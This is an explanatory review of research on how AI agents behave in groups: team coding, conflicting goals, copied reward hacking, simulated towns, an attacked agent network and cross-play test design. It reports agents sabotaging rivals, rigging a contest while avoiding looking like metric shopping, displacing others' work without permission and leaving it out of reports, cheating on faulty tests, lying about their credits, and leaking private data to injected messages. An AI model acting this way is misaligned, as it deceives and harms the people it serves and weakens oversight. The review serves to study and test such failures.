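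The equal budgets make the comparison fair but leave each member of a larger team with less computing power. An owner who can pay for more, as Anthropic did in the bug search, might benefit from a team on tasks where these teams gained nothing.

### Building one program together

Anthropic's game-building experiment gave agents a job that doesn't divide easily. Some newer models coordinated mainly by avoiding one another's files. Anthropic compared groups of up to 80 agents by the share of proposed changes they merged into the common version of the program and by code sharing, which is how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents.

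Suppose an agent wrote 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 10 of the 100 lines in another, and other agents wrote the rest. The agent's score is the average share of each file that other agents wrote, weighted by how many lines the agent wrote in each file. Here that gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. An agent scores 0 if no other agent has worked on the files it edits, and close to 1 if it makes only small contributions to other agents' files. A group's score is the median of its agents' scores.

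Neither file sharing nor merge rate is enough by itself to show whether agents collaborate. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents shared files, but they merged a much smaller fraction of their changes as groups grew from 10 agents to 80. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly divided the program into parts that each agent worked on alone, so a tester who looked only at merge rates would wrongly conclude that they had learned to collaborate.

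That can be a reasonable way to work, and human programmers also divide large programs into modules to avoid interfering with one another. It causes problems when a necessary change crosses several agents' files, or when the pieces don't work together. Anthropic's measures can't show whether either problem occurred, because an agent can merge every change it makes to a file that nobody needs.

They also don't measure the quality of the games, which were all bad. The games didn't run at a playable speed, and their controls were hard to understand. Neither assigning agents to roles such as programming and play-testing nor putting one in charge as chief executive made much difference. In the sepsis experiment, giving one programmer authority over the safety of the whole system did help, so an agent's exact responsibilities may matter.

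### Teams of different models

Of these experiments, only a small supplement to Kim and colleagues' study mixed models from different developers. They tried 13 mixed teams on the web research task, some with models from one developer and some with models from different developers. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, and mixed teams that debated as equals scored 2.0 points higher. Replacing a strong agent with a weak one would usually lower a team's score, so the first result doesn't show that mixing itself did harm.

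Tessera and colleagues made a better comparison, which directly measures the effect of mixing models. In their game, a warrior, a forager and a miner have to survive, gather materials and build. Scores are percentages of the maximum possible reward. Each mixed team's baseline is the average score of its three models when each plays with copies of itself. All six mixed teams scored below their baseline on tasks that required coordination, by 3.3 points on average. On other tasks they scored 1.1 points above it.

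Tessera and colleagues describe five of the six teams as combining different model families, but two of those five use only Google models. Only three teams mix developers, drawing on Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. These three teams' coordination scores averaged 6.1%, compared with 8.8% for the matching uniform teams. The largest drop, 6.9 points, was in one of the all-Google teams, and reassigning roles among its three models roughly halved the drop. In this small sample, how roles were assigned mattered at least as much as which companies had developed the models. Each mixed-developer team played only ten games, and none included Claude.

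Different models may do worse together because they describe the same situation differently. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two agents complementary halves of a maze and required them to agree on every move. Most of the 32 models tested did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. In one game, two Grok 3 agents failed to agree on whether the first number in a location was the row or the column.

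Different models misunderstood each other more often than copies of the same model did. The odds of a disagreement were 40% lower for two copies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. GPT-4.1 mini and the stronger o3 did better together when o3 sent the first message, because o3 explained its map and coordinates at the start. They scored 0.77 with o3 first and 0.62 with GPT-4.1 mini first, on a scale where 1 means solving the maze. These models are now old, so current ones may do much better.

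### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Unlike the agents in these teams, three copies of a Claude model had conflicting goals in an experiment where Anthropic told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in a real deployment. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), and a fourth machine ran the program, a service written in Python. The agents worked for up to four hours and found their changes being undone. Anthropic ran 120 such episodes for each model and recorded how each episode ended.

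Agents on every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, although each was only following its own instructions. They began sabotaging one another by blocking access, shutting down rival programs and disguising their own. The episodes ended in four ways.

| Ending | What happens | What the three principals get |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent shuts the others out | One can get the language it asked for, and the others lose access |
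| Passivity | All but one agent refuse to continue | One can get its language, probably with less damage |
| Truce | All the agents agree to a resolution | It depends on the terms |
| Unsettled | The conflict is still going on after four hours | Nobody has a service they can rely on |

Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in about 118 of their 120 episodes, or 98%. In many successful episodes across the models, the agents realised their instructions conflicted, apologised to one another in notes, removed their harmful code and asked a person to step in. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours, while dozens with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were never settled.

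The truce rate measures only how an episode ended, so it includes episodes in which agents first used force and then reversed it. On a server with real customers, even a temporary lockout could do damage before the truce. More capable agents can use force sooner and more effectively, so a tester would also want to know how many episodes involved no sabotage.

### Whether a truce serves the principals

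If the agents agree to stop and ask a person to decide, the choice stays with their principals. The principals have to wait, but none of them loses without knowing it.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the matter themselves with a performance contest between the languages. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. In its reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents handed over the program and abandoned their users' instructions. Anthropic counts this as a truce because all three agents agreed.

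Whether it was a good outcome depends on who the principals are. If all three users work for one company that mainly needs a fast, stable service, the contest may have served it well. If they are independent customers, two of them have lost to a biased test they didn't know about. Under the standard in *MPAC*, the principals have to agree or choose the arbiter, and an agreement among their agents counts only if the principals have authorised it. A lawyer can negotiate a settlement but normally needs the client's consent to accept it. An agent could likewise report the proposed terms and get consent before giving anything up.

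This experiment also can't show whether agents concede too readily, because it leaves little room for a compromise that gives all three users what they asked for. An agent that gave way whenever it met resistance would do well on truces, but it would needlessly fail its principal in the sorting example, where both programmers can have what they want.

Agents can also sacrifice their own tasks for a group without any such conflict. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes agents on OpenAI models that risked or ended their own runs to gain information for what they called the "collective" (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Some volunteered. Others had little budget left or believed they were already disqualified, and "recruiter" agents pressed them to take part.

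### Conflicts between different developers' models

The main limit of Anthropic's experiments is that every agent ran on a Claude model, and each conflict was between copies of the same model. Davidson and colleagues found that copies disagree less often than different models do, which suggests that different models would have more difficulty reaching a truce.

*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest test across developers, covering 17 models from six developers in 268 cases. In each case, another task was already using something the agent needed, such as disk space, a locked file or a meeting room. The agent was technically able to remove the obstacle, but nobody had given it permission. In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own task and made the other one fail. One agent cancelled a team's recurring meeting to book the room for a client, then reported only the booking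 and the invitations it had sent.

With the same scaffold, this happened in 25.2% of runs for Claude Sonnet 5 and 61.2% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and deliberately interfered with the other task in about two-thirds of those. Among agents that reported the conflict to their user, only 19.4% stopped and let the user decide. After successful takeovers, 31.9% of final messages mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. Asking agents to avoid affecting existing work lowered the takeover rate by only about six percentage points.

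Xie and colleagues tested only one side of a conflict, because the other side was a running program or a booking, which can't respond. Claude Sonnet 5's lower rate therefore doesn't show how it would react if a Qwen agent displaced its work. It might give way, fight back or propose a truce, which the Qwen agent might reject. Anthropic's experiment allowed all of these responses, but only between copies of one model.

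## How behaviour spreads through a population and changes over time

An agent that seizes a shared server or cancels another team's meeting does limited damage unless many agents behave the same way. They might do so because they run on the same model and independently make the same decision, or because they copy another agent they have observed. A record of the group's actions can look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ because keeping agents apart prevents copying without changing behaviour that comes from a shared model.

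A shared habit can make agents fail on the same tasks without making any of them fail more often. Suppose ten agents each get 10% of tasks wrong. If their errors are independent, six or more of them will fail on the same task about once in 6,800 tasks. If they all run on the same model and fail on exactly the same tasks, all ten will fail on one task in ten. Testing the agents one at a time would show a 10% error rate in both cases.

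### The same choice without copying

Agents that share a model may make the same choice without copying one another. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their work, though they had all started at the same time and had little opportunity to copy. The evidence from Anthropic's writing workshop is clearer, because agents in one run couldn't see the stories from another. Agents in separate runs still gave their first story the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. The shared model is the likely cause.

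Agents often chose similar projects even when they could communicate. Anthropic told another group of agents to work together and each create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can translate its own code. Agents with similar projects also ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

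Duplicate projects waste some effort, but identical behaviour can do more harm when agents share a limited resource. Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a slot about 30 times a second. Asking often is a reasonable tactic for one agent, but it stops working when every agent does it. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

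Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. Anthropic doesn't report how often such coincidences didn't occur, or whether groups running on models from several developers would have had fewer.

### Trusting the wrong source

When agents rely on one another's reports, one agent's error or lie can affect the others. In one Anthropic test, an agent received reports from four sources, one of which lied. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so the liar eventually contradicted the honest sources. Newer Claude models came closer than older ones to the results of an agent that ignores the liar as soon as two other sources contradict it.

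In Anthropic's test with divided evidence, agents had the opposite problem and gave too little weight to information that only one of them had. Groups of four chose between two options, such as two job candidates. Facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups running on every model except Mythos 5 chose correctly less than half the time.

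Making agents more suspicious in general would help with the liar but make the second problem worse, since the agent with the decisive fact also contradicts the others. Agents therefore need a way to judge which sources to trust, and agents from different companies that meet for the first time have no shared history to base this on.

### One cheat in the record

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested copying directly. Agents solved programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass a test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if its code returned the wrong answer the test expected.

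In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' earlier code. An automatic check usually labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. The table shows results from several of the experiments, all run on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| An empty team record | 6% |
| The problem and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
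| One accepted cheat in the record | 96% |
| An accepted cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The statement about acceptance caused a lot of cheating even before agents had anything to copy. In live teams that received it, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. In later rounds, 94% of agents that could see an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. That comparison probably overstates the effect of copying, because teammates work on the same problem and some problems lead to more cheating than others. Vaid's planted records avoid this bias. Adding one accepted cheat to a record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%, a smaller but still very large effect.

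Agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take it as permission or because they learn that it works, and there is evidence for both. When Vaid removed the labels from the record, 74 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 with the labels. When the record presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 cheated, compared with all 84 when it presented the same cheat as a teammate's. Much of the effect therefore depends on neither approval nor a teammate. But showing a working cheat to agents that worked alone raised the cheating rate only from 7% to 20%, so the example seems to matter more when agents also believe that passing the tests is what counts.

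Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, a warning in the team chat brought cheating down to 20%. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the same warning. A note that an honest agent left in the record next to its own code had almost no effect.

Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on new work, but mainly within the same conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen a cheat accepted and 32% if it hadn't. Replacing an agent may therefore remove most of the effect, as long as the accepted cheat is no longer in the shared record.

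Some models copied cheating much more readily than others. When the record showed one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This doesn't establish that Anthropic's models are generally resistant, because Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

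The study's total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once for every round it played, so the number of different agents was closer to 12,000. That is still a large sample, but the study is limited by its tasks, which were all programming problems with one faulty test.

### From neighbour to neighbour

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and could see its six neighbours' unlabelled submissions from the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. On the first problem, when the planted honest agents stayed silent, cheating among the other agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating ended at 12%. Across the networks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of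 the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

Most of the early cheating can't have been copying. In the first of those rounds, only the planted cheater's six neighbours could have seen a cheat, and they made up at most 3% of the 191 agents under test in each network. Seeing honest teammates fail may have been one cause, because it shows agents that the permitted approach won't pass. In another of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none when the record was empty.

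Cheating didn't spread on the second problem, where every agent followed the rule despite the planted cheater. The published counts imply that four networks worked on that problem, and that the main network result, the rise to 30%, comes from four networks working on one other problem. That result shows that a cheat can spread without approval, but not how often it would.

### Drifting towards the same answer

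Agents can also converge when nobody cheats and the scoring rewards them for being different. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed three months of news and had agents forecast real events as the articles arrived. In one experiment, three agents on DeepSeek V3.2 could see only the group's combined forecast for each question. Goel and colleagues told them that their score rewarded useful forecasts that differed from the group's, but the agents still moved towards the combined forecast.

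In this experiment, the agents' forecasts converged because the agents saw the combined forecast, not because they shared a model. Copies of the same model that forecast separately drifted apart over time. The convergence didn't make the forecasts noticeably better or worse, so a system that uses several agents to get independent opinions could lose that independence without any change in its average score. The experiment had only three agents, all running the same model.

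Conversation can narrow what agents write about even when they have no task. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had groups of three agents talk without a set topic for up to 1,000 rounds. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of what they wrote soon stopped moving further from its starting point. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, covered a wider range of meanings.

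Kong and colleagues tried 13 remedies, including different prompts, larger groups, removing the agents' memory and combining models from different families. None reliably restored a wide range of coherent ideas. Superficial measures of diversity can mislead, most clearly when the researchers increased the randomness of the models' word choices. At the highest setting, Microsoft's Phi-4 used about 36 times as many different words as at the lowest, but its range of meanings shrank.

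A similar plateau appeared when a single model responded only to its own earlier text. Agents may therefore converge without deferring to one another, because each keeps building on a growing shared history. The result for mixed groups is also inconclusive, because Kong and colleagues ran only three simulations per condition and could have missed a moderate benefit. Their models also kept recognisably different styles and drifted in different directions on some themes.

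### Five simulated worlds

The longest experiment with models from different developers comes from Emergence AI, a company that sells agent systems to businesses. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. In four of the towns, all ten agents ran on one model. The fifth had two agents on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini. The starting conditions, rules and ten roles were the same in every town.

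The agents had more than 120 tools. They could talk, publish articles, search the internet, vote on laws, punch one another, steal and burn buildings. An agent died if its energy ran out, and restoring energy cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved a grant. The agents could also vote to remove a member.

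| World | Survivors | Violence, as rated in the paper | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 32 | 18 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Extreme | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Extreme | 12 | 5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Low | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | Medium | 15 | 12 |

Peaceful behaviour and survival didn't always go together. All the Gemini agents survived despite constant violence, and all the GPT-5-mini agents died although they rarely broke the rules. They acted but didn't coordinate, and they cast no votes on the proposals before them. In the Grok world, two agents punched each other within hours of the start, and retaliation continued until the population died out.

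The Claude world was the most orderly but also had the most confirmed lies, at 18. Its agents passed nearly everything they proposed, with 98% of votes in favour. In most of the lies, an agent told others that it had no credits and would soon shut down, when the credit records showed that it had some. Akkil and colleagues excluded 11 more cases in which agents spread false claims as part of declared experiments.

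Those deceptions started late. In the Claude world, an automatic classifier flagged no actions on the first nine dates in the log and 29 on later dates. Akkil and colleagues argue that early data could help predict how a world will end, because the worlds had clearly diverged within a week. That may work for violence, but a one-week test would have missed every deception found in the Claude world.

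### The same models in mixed company

If agents on each model had survived at the same rate in the mixed world as in their own, five would have lived (both Claude agents and all three Gemini agents), but only three did. The composition effect, the gap between a mixture's result and the weighted average of the uniform results, is therefore −2 survivors, or −20 percentage points. The paper doesn't list the survivors by model, but at least two agents on Claude or Gemini must have died.

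Rule-breaking changed in the other direction. The table shows the percentage of each model's actions that broke a rule.

| Model | In its own world | In the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Weighting these rates by the number of agents on each model gives an expected rate of 3.1% for the mixture, but the actual rate was about 1.5%. The mixed world therefore had less crime than expected, yet more of its agents died. A test that measured only crime and a test that measured only survival would have led to opposite conclusions about mixing these models.

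Akkil and colleagues describe the changes as normative drift, meaning that agents adapt to the standards of those around them. In their view, less violent neighbours restrained Grok. But the agents' roles may explain part of the drop. In the mixed world, Grok agents were the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. Gemini agents were the conflict mediator, instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", and the resource strategist, who could use credits to destabilise rivals. In the all-Grok world, the agents in those two roles took part in the early violence. A fairer comparison would match each agent with the agent in the same role in the other world.

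The evidence that Claude became less law-abiding comes from one agent, Kade. Kade broke no rules in 1,826 actions in the Claude world. In the mixed world, a Gemini agent called Flora burned down Kade's home twice, along with many other buildings. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. Akkil and colleagues count the threat and two thefts as Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions. Kade targeted the agent that had harmed it and did not commit arson, so this looks more like retaliation than imitation.

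The number of crimes in the mixed world rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour reached a limit or that the agents developed some restraint. Since seven of the ten agents died during the run, there may also have been fewer left to commit crimes.

### How much the simulation can establish

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and found the same broad pattern, but they published figures for only one run per world. A difference of two survivors could therefore be ordinary variation between runs. A single theft or fire can also affect the survival of several agents in the same town, so ten agents in one town are not ten independent trials.

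The models were mostly the cheaper ones from each developer, and newer models have since replaced them. Akkil and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models, but press coverage did so anyway. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) ran under a headline that called Claude the safest and attributed 180 crimes to Grok.

The rules also encouraged some of the behaviour that the experiment counted as harmful. The prompt told agents that they could gain influence by physically dominating others, although it added that physical violence was criminal. It also urged them to act and warned that empty talk would use up their energy. An agent deployed to book travel or manage invoices has no tool for punching others and doesn't die when it runs out of credit. The results are therefore better evidence that the same model can behave differently around different agents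 than of how often commercial agents would commit crimes.

Emergence AI has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Verdict reports that the company builds agents and systems that coordinate them for businesses, and that the study appeared alongside a call for stronger guardrails. This doesn't make the data wrong, and the company released its prompts, settings and logs so others could check them. The paper has unresolved inconsistencies. It gives Flora's arsons as 28 in one place and 56 in another, and it states that the Grok agents died within four days, although its daily log shows new violations in that world on a sixth date.

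### A live network with many principals

Experiments on live platforms can include agents that already have relationships and reputations. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a human principal. The agents had weeks of conversation history and could post in forums, send private messages, trade and vote on one another's posts. They had different instructions and memories, but all ran on OpenAI models.

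In one test, the researchers sent one agent a message that asked for its principal's private data and told it to pass the request on. All six agents in the test disclosed the data and forwarded the request. The message circulated for more than 12 minutes and triggered over 100 model calls at the principals' expense. It stopped only when the agents reached their usage limits.

False information also spread. The researchers manipulated one agent into posting an invented accusation about another, and the post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Some agents added made-up evidence, and one that objected received more downvotes than upvotes. In a different attack, several accounts controlled by one attacker vouched for one another. Many agents accepted this as independent confirmation and disclosed private information. They had tried to verify what they heard, but the attacker controlled every source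 they checked.

Protective behaviour also spread. One agent's statement about privacy became a top post, and other agents later repeated its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. This matches Vaid's finding that warnings can reduce copying, though here the warnings spread without anyone planting them.

Microsoft Research presents these as case studies, without success rates or a comparison network. The test in which the message reached every targeted agent involved six agents, so it doesn't show that the message would have spread to all 100. Microsoft has also contrasted GPT-5's difficulties on this network with an earlier marketplace test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to attacks. The two tests differed in both model and setting, so comparing them can't show which accounts for the different results.

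### Does a mixture of models limit shared failures?

Mixing models should help most when failures come from a shared weakness. If half the agents in the job-queue experiment had preferred to wait, the queue would have received far fewer requests. An attack designed for one model may also fail on another. In the shared-risk game described earlier, adding one Grok agent to each group of five Qwen agents was enough to make most groups succeed.

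A different model can also introduce a failure that the rest of the group would have avoided. In the same game, one Qwen agent made most groups of Gemini agents fail. Mixing models also doesn't reliably keep their opinions diverse once agents see one another's answers. Kong and colleagues found that mixed groups were not reliably more diverse, and mixed groups also converged in the scoring experiments in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*.

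Vaid's figures show how the effect can depend on which model joins. Suppose a team of four agents working on a problem is told that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With no cheat in the record, GPT-4.1 cheats 9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Luna cheats 44% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 has not cheated in the evidence so far. If the agents decide independently at first, the chance that at least one cheats is as follows.

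| Team | Chance of at least one initial cheat |
|---|---|
| Four GPT-4.1 agents | 31% |
| Three GPT-4.1 agents and one GPT-5.6 Luna agent | 58% |
| Three GPT-4.1 agents and one Claude Opus 5.5 agent | 25% |

Each GPT-4.1 agent that sees an accepted cheat in the record has an 86% chance of cheating. Adding the Luna agent therefore makes the team more diverse and nearly doubles the risk that cheating will spread, while adding the Claude agent lowers the risk only slightly. Vaid didn't test mixed teams, so this calculation assumes that agents copy a cheat from another developer's model as readily as one from their own.

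## How to design tests that cover more of the range

Vaid's rates for individual models give only a rough estimate of how often a mixed team would cheat, and nobody can test every possible mixture. Testers therefore have to choose which conditions to vary, what to record and which runs are worth paying for. Most methods for making these choices come from research on game-playing programs, and each catches problems that the others miss.

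### What to vary

Experiments so far point to eight factors that can change what happens when agents meet.

| Factor | Example settings | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Models and versions | Each developer's current model and the previous one | Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50% to 6% in three generations |
| Scaffolds | With or without a memory of past partners | Remembering partners' choices reversed which of two security alerts a group dismissed more often |
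| Principals' goals | The best deal for one side, or a fair one | Telling Claude Haiku that only its own payoff mattered nearly ended its pointless contributions to a pool |
| Incentives | Payoffs, penalties, contracts | Contracts restored cooperation among models that defected in one-off games |
| Communication and identity | Public board or private channel, fixed or changing names | Claude sellers with a private channel agreed price floors by round 3 |
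| Population size | 4, 16 or 64 agents | Welfare in a public goods game settled at 65% in groups of four and 4% in groups of 64 |
| Duration | One meeting, ten rounds, several weeks | The lies in the all-Claude town started after the first nine dates in its log |
| Shocks and hostile agents | A lost resource, a planted liar | One message got six agents to disclose private data and pass the request on |

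*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, adds several conditions to this list, including where agents store shared information, which agents hold passwords or can spend money, and who can monitor them. These conditions often change together. A shared memory, for example, affects both which agents can influence one another and what a monitor can see. Testers should change one condition at a time where possible, and otherwise report everything that changed.

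The effect of one factor can also depend on another. In *PieArena* (2026), where models negotiate with one another, better scaffolds helped weak models much more than the strongest ones and changed the ranking. A tester who used only one scaffold could have mistaken its effect for a difference between models.

### What to measure

Suppose two groups of agents, A and B, each schedule deliveries for three shops, and in both groups the shops' combined gain averages 300 a day. In group A, each shop gains 100 every day. In group B, one shop gains 240 on average and the others 30 each, the total varies between 100 and 500, and the lorries cost local residents 80 a day in noise and blocked streets. After a road closure, group A recovers by the next day, while group B takes two weeks.

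The shops' average total is the same, so testers need more measures to tell the groups apart:

- **Total welfare** adds up everyone's gains and losses, including the residents'. It is 300 for A and 220 for B.
- **Distribution** includes how the worst-off do. The worst-off shop gains 100 in A and 30 in B.
- **Harm to third parties** is how much worse off outsiders are than they would be without the agents.
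- **Volatility** is how much results swing, both within a run and between runs.
- **Recovery** is how long the system takes to return to normal after a shock, if it does.

*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) mapped a selection of existing tests in which agents use tools or deal with people and other agents. Most scored only whether the agent completed its task, and few scored whether it recovered from mistakes or coped with disruption. Many of these tests already record every step, so testers could often measure recovery without running anything new.

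### Cross-play matrices

A cross-play matrix is a table with a row and a column for each model. Each cell holds the average payoff the row's model gets when paired with the column's model, so the diagonal holds the self-play results. To fill in the matrix, testers keep the task, scaffolds and instructions the same and run every pairing many times, with each model in each role.

Swapping the roles matters because a model's role can decide the result. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos included a game in which two players want to go out together, but one prefers the opera and the other football. When the models answered without reasoning first, 11 of the 12 pairings settled mostly or entirely on the opera, the first player's preference, whichever model had that role. The opera was also listed first, so testers should vary the order of the options too.

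Testing a model only against copies of itself can be very misleading. *SocialGym* (2026) includes Werewolf, a party game in which a few players (the werewolves) secretly work against the rest (the villagers). GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games as the werewolves against other models, but only 37% when it also played the villagers, probably because villagers on the same model were harder to fool.

The most encouraging cross-play results come from games in which all players share one score. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) gave four models from OpenAI and Anthropic up to two hours to write a program that would play well with partners it had never met. While writing, the model could test its program only with copies of itself. Each model wrote six programs for each game, and every pairing of programs played 1,024 times.

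In one version of Yokai, a cooperative card game, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 7.5 with their own copies and 7.3 with programs that Astra had written in separate runs. Agents trained with an older method scored 7.5 with their own copies but 1.6 with agents from separate runs, because each run had settled on its own conventions. Programs written by different models also worked well together, scoring higher in every version of Yokai and of Overcooked V2, a cooking game, than agents from separate runs of the best earlier method.

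These results suggest that the misunderstandings Davidson and colleagues found in their maze may become less common as models improve. Weaker models did worse in the same tests, though even Claude Opus 5's score fell from 209 points to 120 on one kitchen layout when its programs came from separate runs. But no player could gain from another's loss, so the experiment can't show how the same models would bargain or compete.

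### Placing agents in unfamiliar company

A company that makes self-driving cars doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, use this example to explain why a test should cover both cases. In Melting Pot, the agents under test are called focal agents, and the unfamiliar agents around them are the background population. Each scenario combines a background population with a substrate, which is the simulated world and its rules. Melting Pot has more than 80 scenarios.

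A test has four steps:

1. Developers train the focal agents in the substrate, without access to the background population.
2. Testers separately train the background agents by trial and reward, then stop their learning.
3. Testers mix the two. In resident mode, focal agents are the majority, for example six of eight players. In visitor mode they are the minority.
4. Testers average the focal agents' rewards. If *m* of the players are focal and player *i* earns *R*ᵢ, the score is the sum of the focal *R*ᵢ divided by *m*.

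Resident mode tests whether a group keeps cooperating when a few outsiders join. Visitor mode tests whether a newcomer can recognise and follow local customs. A third mode fills every place with copies of one agent to show what would happen if everyone behaved that way. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) assumes that the agents being tested already know the environment, so that the test isolates how they cope with unfamiliar agents.

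The score leaves out the background agents' rewards, so a focal agent could raise it by exploiting them. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring the background agents' average reward and how evenly they share it. They found that agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward were often less robust with unfamiliar agents than those trained to maximise their own, so developers can't assume that training for group reward prepares an agent for unfamiliar partners.

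Testing only one mix where a strategy is in the majority and one where it is in the minority can miss a threshold between them. Willis and colleagues found the point where earnings collapsed by varying the mix of collective and selfish strategies step by step, with 200 random draws for each mix.

Chirra and colleagues point out that background agents can be varied and unfamiliar without resembling the partners an agent will meet. For commercial agents, the obvious remedy is to build the background population from rivals' current models and common scaffolds, if testers can get access to them.

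The Concordia contest applied the Melting Pot method to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 teams submitted agents. The agents faced situations such as haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, deciding whether to strike and negotiating an alliance between villages. Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers ranked the agents on 14 scenarios the teams had never seen.

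Agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in each scenario, to 1, the highest. Only five agents clearly beat the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". The organisers had labelled each scenario in advance with the skills it required. The average agent's expected score fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for each of these skills a scenario required: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, so their agents may have been too closely adapted to them. Without unseen scenarios, the contest would have overstated how well the agents cooperate.

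Every agent in the contest ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small and now long-outdated Google model, and teams submitted only scaffolds. This kept richer teams from buying an advantage, but it meant the contest compared scaffolds rather than developers. Most scenarios rewarded cooperation by design, so a high score wouldn't show that an agent would refuse to join a cartel.

### Which strategies would spread

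A cross-play matrix can also help predict how a population would change if users switched to strategies that earn more. Let *A*ᵢⱼ be the payoff of strategy *i* against strategy *j*, and *x*ⱼ the share of agents using *j*. Strategy *i* then earns *f*ᵢ, the sum of *A*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ over all *j*, and the population's average is *f̄*, the sum of *x*ᵢ*f*ᵢ. In replicator dynamics, the standard model, the share of *i* grows at the rate *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*). Testers start from a likely mixture and update the shares until they stop changing. They then add a few newcomers and check whether the newcomers' share grows.

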